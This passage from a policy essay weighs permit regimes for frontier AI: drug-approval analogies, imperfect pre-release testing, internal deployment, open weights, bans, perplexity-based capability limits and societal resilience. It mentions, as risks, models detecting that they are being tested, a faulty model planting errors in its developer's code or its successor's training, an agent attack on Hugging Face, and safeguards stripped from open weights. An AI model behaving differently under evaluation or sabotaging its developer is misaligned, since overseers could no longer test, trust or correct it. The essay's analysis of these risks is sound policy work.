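- A pill is a fixed substance, while a model changes with each update and each tool that a customer attaches to it, so it is hard to say which product the agency has approved.
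- Drug regulators know roughly what kinds of harm to look for. With frontier models, nobody may be able to list the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely they are.
- A drug's side effects mostly stay with the patient, but harm from a model can spread to people who never used it.
- Developers, cloud companies and the businesses that build on a model all influence its risks, so it is unclear who should apply for approval.

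These objections weaken the case for copying the drug system more than the case for requiring permission. A regulator could approve a particular version with particular tools and require a new application after a major change. The uncertainty about possible harms is a harder problem, since an agency cannot design a trial for a danger that nobody has thought of. But that uncertainty also makes release without permission riskier. Carpenter and Ezell themselves expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to overcome some of the difficulties.

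### Would weak tests make the permit useless?

Tests of frontier models miss dangers, partly because some models detect that they are being tested. Opponents of permits conclude that a permit would give false assurance of safety. Whether they are right depends on how bad the harm would be.

Suppose ten of 100 new models are dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch six of them but wrongly fail nine of the 90 safe ones. Every review takes a month, and each safe model that fails waits another three. Requiring a permit then delays safe models by a total of 117 months (90 × 1 + 9 × 3) and prevents six dangerous releases. The requirement is worthwhile if one dangerous release does more harm than delaying a useful model by about 20 months (117 ÷ 6). A model that leaks customers' addresses would probably not do that much harm, but one that helps to cause an epidemic certainly would.

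The calculation assumes that people remain as cautious as before about the four dangerous models that pass. If hospitals drop their own checks because a model has a government licence, those four may do more harm than they would have without one. A licence should therefore state what the regulator tested and what it did not.

A regulator also needs the staff to do the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates models, to check them before release. The check would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Private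 testers would depend for their income on the companies they judge.

One objection to permits is that they protect established companies. A $10 million review would add only 1% to the expenses of a developer that has spent $1 billion on training, but it would ruin a start-up with $5 million. A high threshold avoids most of this problem, because the few laboratories that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can also afford a review. But training methods improve, and cheaper models will eventually have the abilities that worry regulators today. The law will miss those models unless the threshold is lowered, which would extend the requirement to smaller firms. It would be fairer to lower the threshold when necessary and have the state pay for small companies' tests.

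Foreign competition is a stronger objection. A permit for sale applies to foreign and domestic companies alike, so it need not disadvantage domestic developers at home. But it may slow them abroad, and it does not stop a foreign laboratory from building something dangerous. Governments that want to control development itself need agreements with other countries. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for this, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

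### The danger can come before the sale

A release permit would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened while OpenAI's agents were still being tested. A permit also would not control how a company uses a model internally. Developers increasingly use their best models to write code and do research, sometimes for months before releasing them. A faulty model could plant errors in the company's software or influence the training of its successor, even if it is never released.

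Existing law has few rules for this stage. Under the AI Act, a model generally does not count as placed on the market if a company uses it only for internal work that is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. Signatories of the code promise to assess risks during development too, but the clearest legal duties still depend on a release. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the state cannot order a company to stop.

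The SAFE AI Act would go much further by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, or the resources the developer puts into them. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Companies will object that inspectors in their laboratories could leak secrets and slow down ordinary work, and both risks are real. A narrower rule would require permission only before a company first gives a much more capable model access to the company's systems or the internet. That step resembles a drug maker first giving its product to people. The company could still train and study the model in isolation without permission.

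### Open weights cannot have a trial period

Restricted access depends on the developer being able to withdraw it, and a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability. Users can then remove many of the original safeguards through further training, and the Commission's power to recall the model has little effect.

The case for publication is still substantial. Independent researchers can examine an open model without its developer's consent, which partly addresses the complaint that outsiders cannot inspect frontier development. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. The hospital can also keep using a version that works, whereas a company that sells access over the internet can change or withdraw its model overnight.

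Supporters of open weights also argue that regulators should count only the *marginal risk*, the danger that a new release adds to what people can already do with search engines and existing models. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration accepted this approach and recommended that the government monitor open weights rather than restrict them. The argument supports releasing a model that is no more capable than others already available for download, but not the first model with a new and dangerous ability.

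Comparing each new model only with its latest rival can also mislead regulators. If each release is 5 percent more dangerous than the one before, every release will look harmless, but after 15 of them the danger will have doubled. Regulators should therefore compare each model with a fixed starting point as well.

One workable rule would require developers to offer a model on their own servers for a set period before publishing its weights. During that time they could watch for misuse and let outside experts attack the safeguards. The AI Act does not require such a period, but it does not exempt open models with systemic risk from its main safety duties. A national rule would not affect weights published abroad. If foreign developers published comparable models six months later, the rule would delay the availability of such weights by six months, and its value would depend on what people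 did in that time.

### Prohibition, capability limits and resilience

Some people think that permits for individual models may be too weak to deal with future AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a call to ban developing *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

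The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug laws do, but it also stops the work that might supply the proof. Researchers could study control on weaker systems, though they could not be sure that the results would hold for a much stronger one. Supporters can answer that if nobody can show beforehand that a system will remain under control, that is a reason not to build it. This argument is most persuasive for a system that nobody could bring back under control. Enforcement is the larger problem, because if one country banned these systems, others could still allow them.

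In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a less absolute approach, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would apply to development, so they would also cover models that a company never sells.

Such a system needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

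perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute while training a model.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to work together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Two models could both have a perplexity of 4 even if one had only learned to predict text and the other had also learned, through reinforcement learning, to break into computers. A limit on perplexity alone would treat them as equally dangerous. Regulators would also need to test for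 particular skills, and those tests have the weaknesses that made a simple measure attractive.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. In practice, this could mean that software makers fix flaws faster, laboratories check who orders dangerous genetic material, and hospitals keep enough staff to carry on if an AI system fails.

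Resilience protects people from foreign models, stolen models and open weights as well as licensed ones, which no permit can do. But it takes time to build. A hospital cannot replace its old software in a week, and a town cannot protect its water supply on the day a new hacking tool appears. A delay before release gives them time to prepare, if they know what is coming. Project Glasswing used a restricted release to let software makers look for flaws before the public could use the same tool to find them. A regulator could use a permit the same way, delaying a model's release until the makers of the most important software have had, say, 60 days to repair the flaws the model found.
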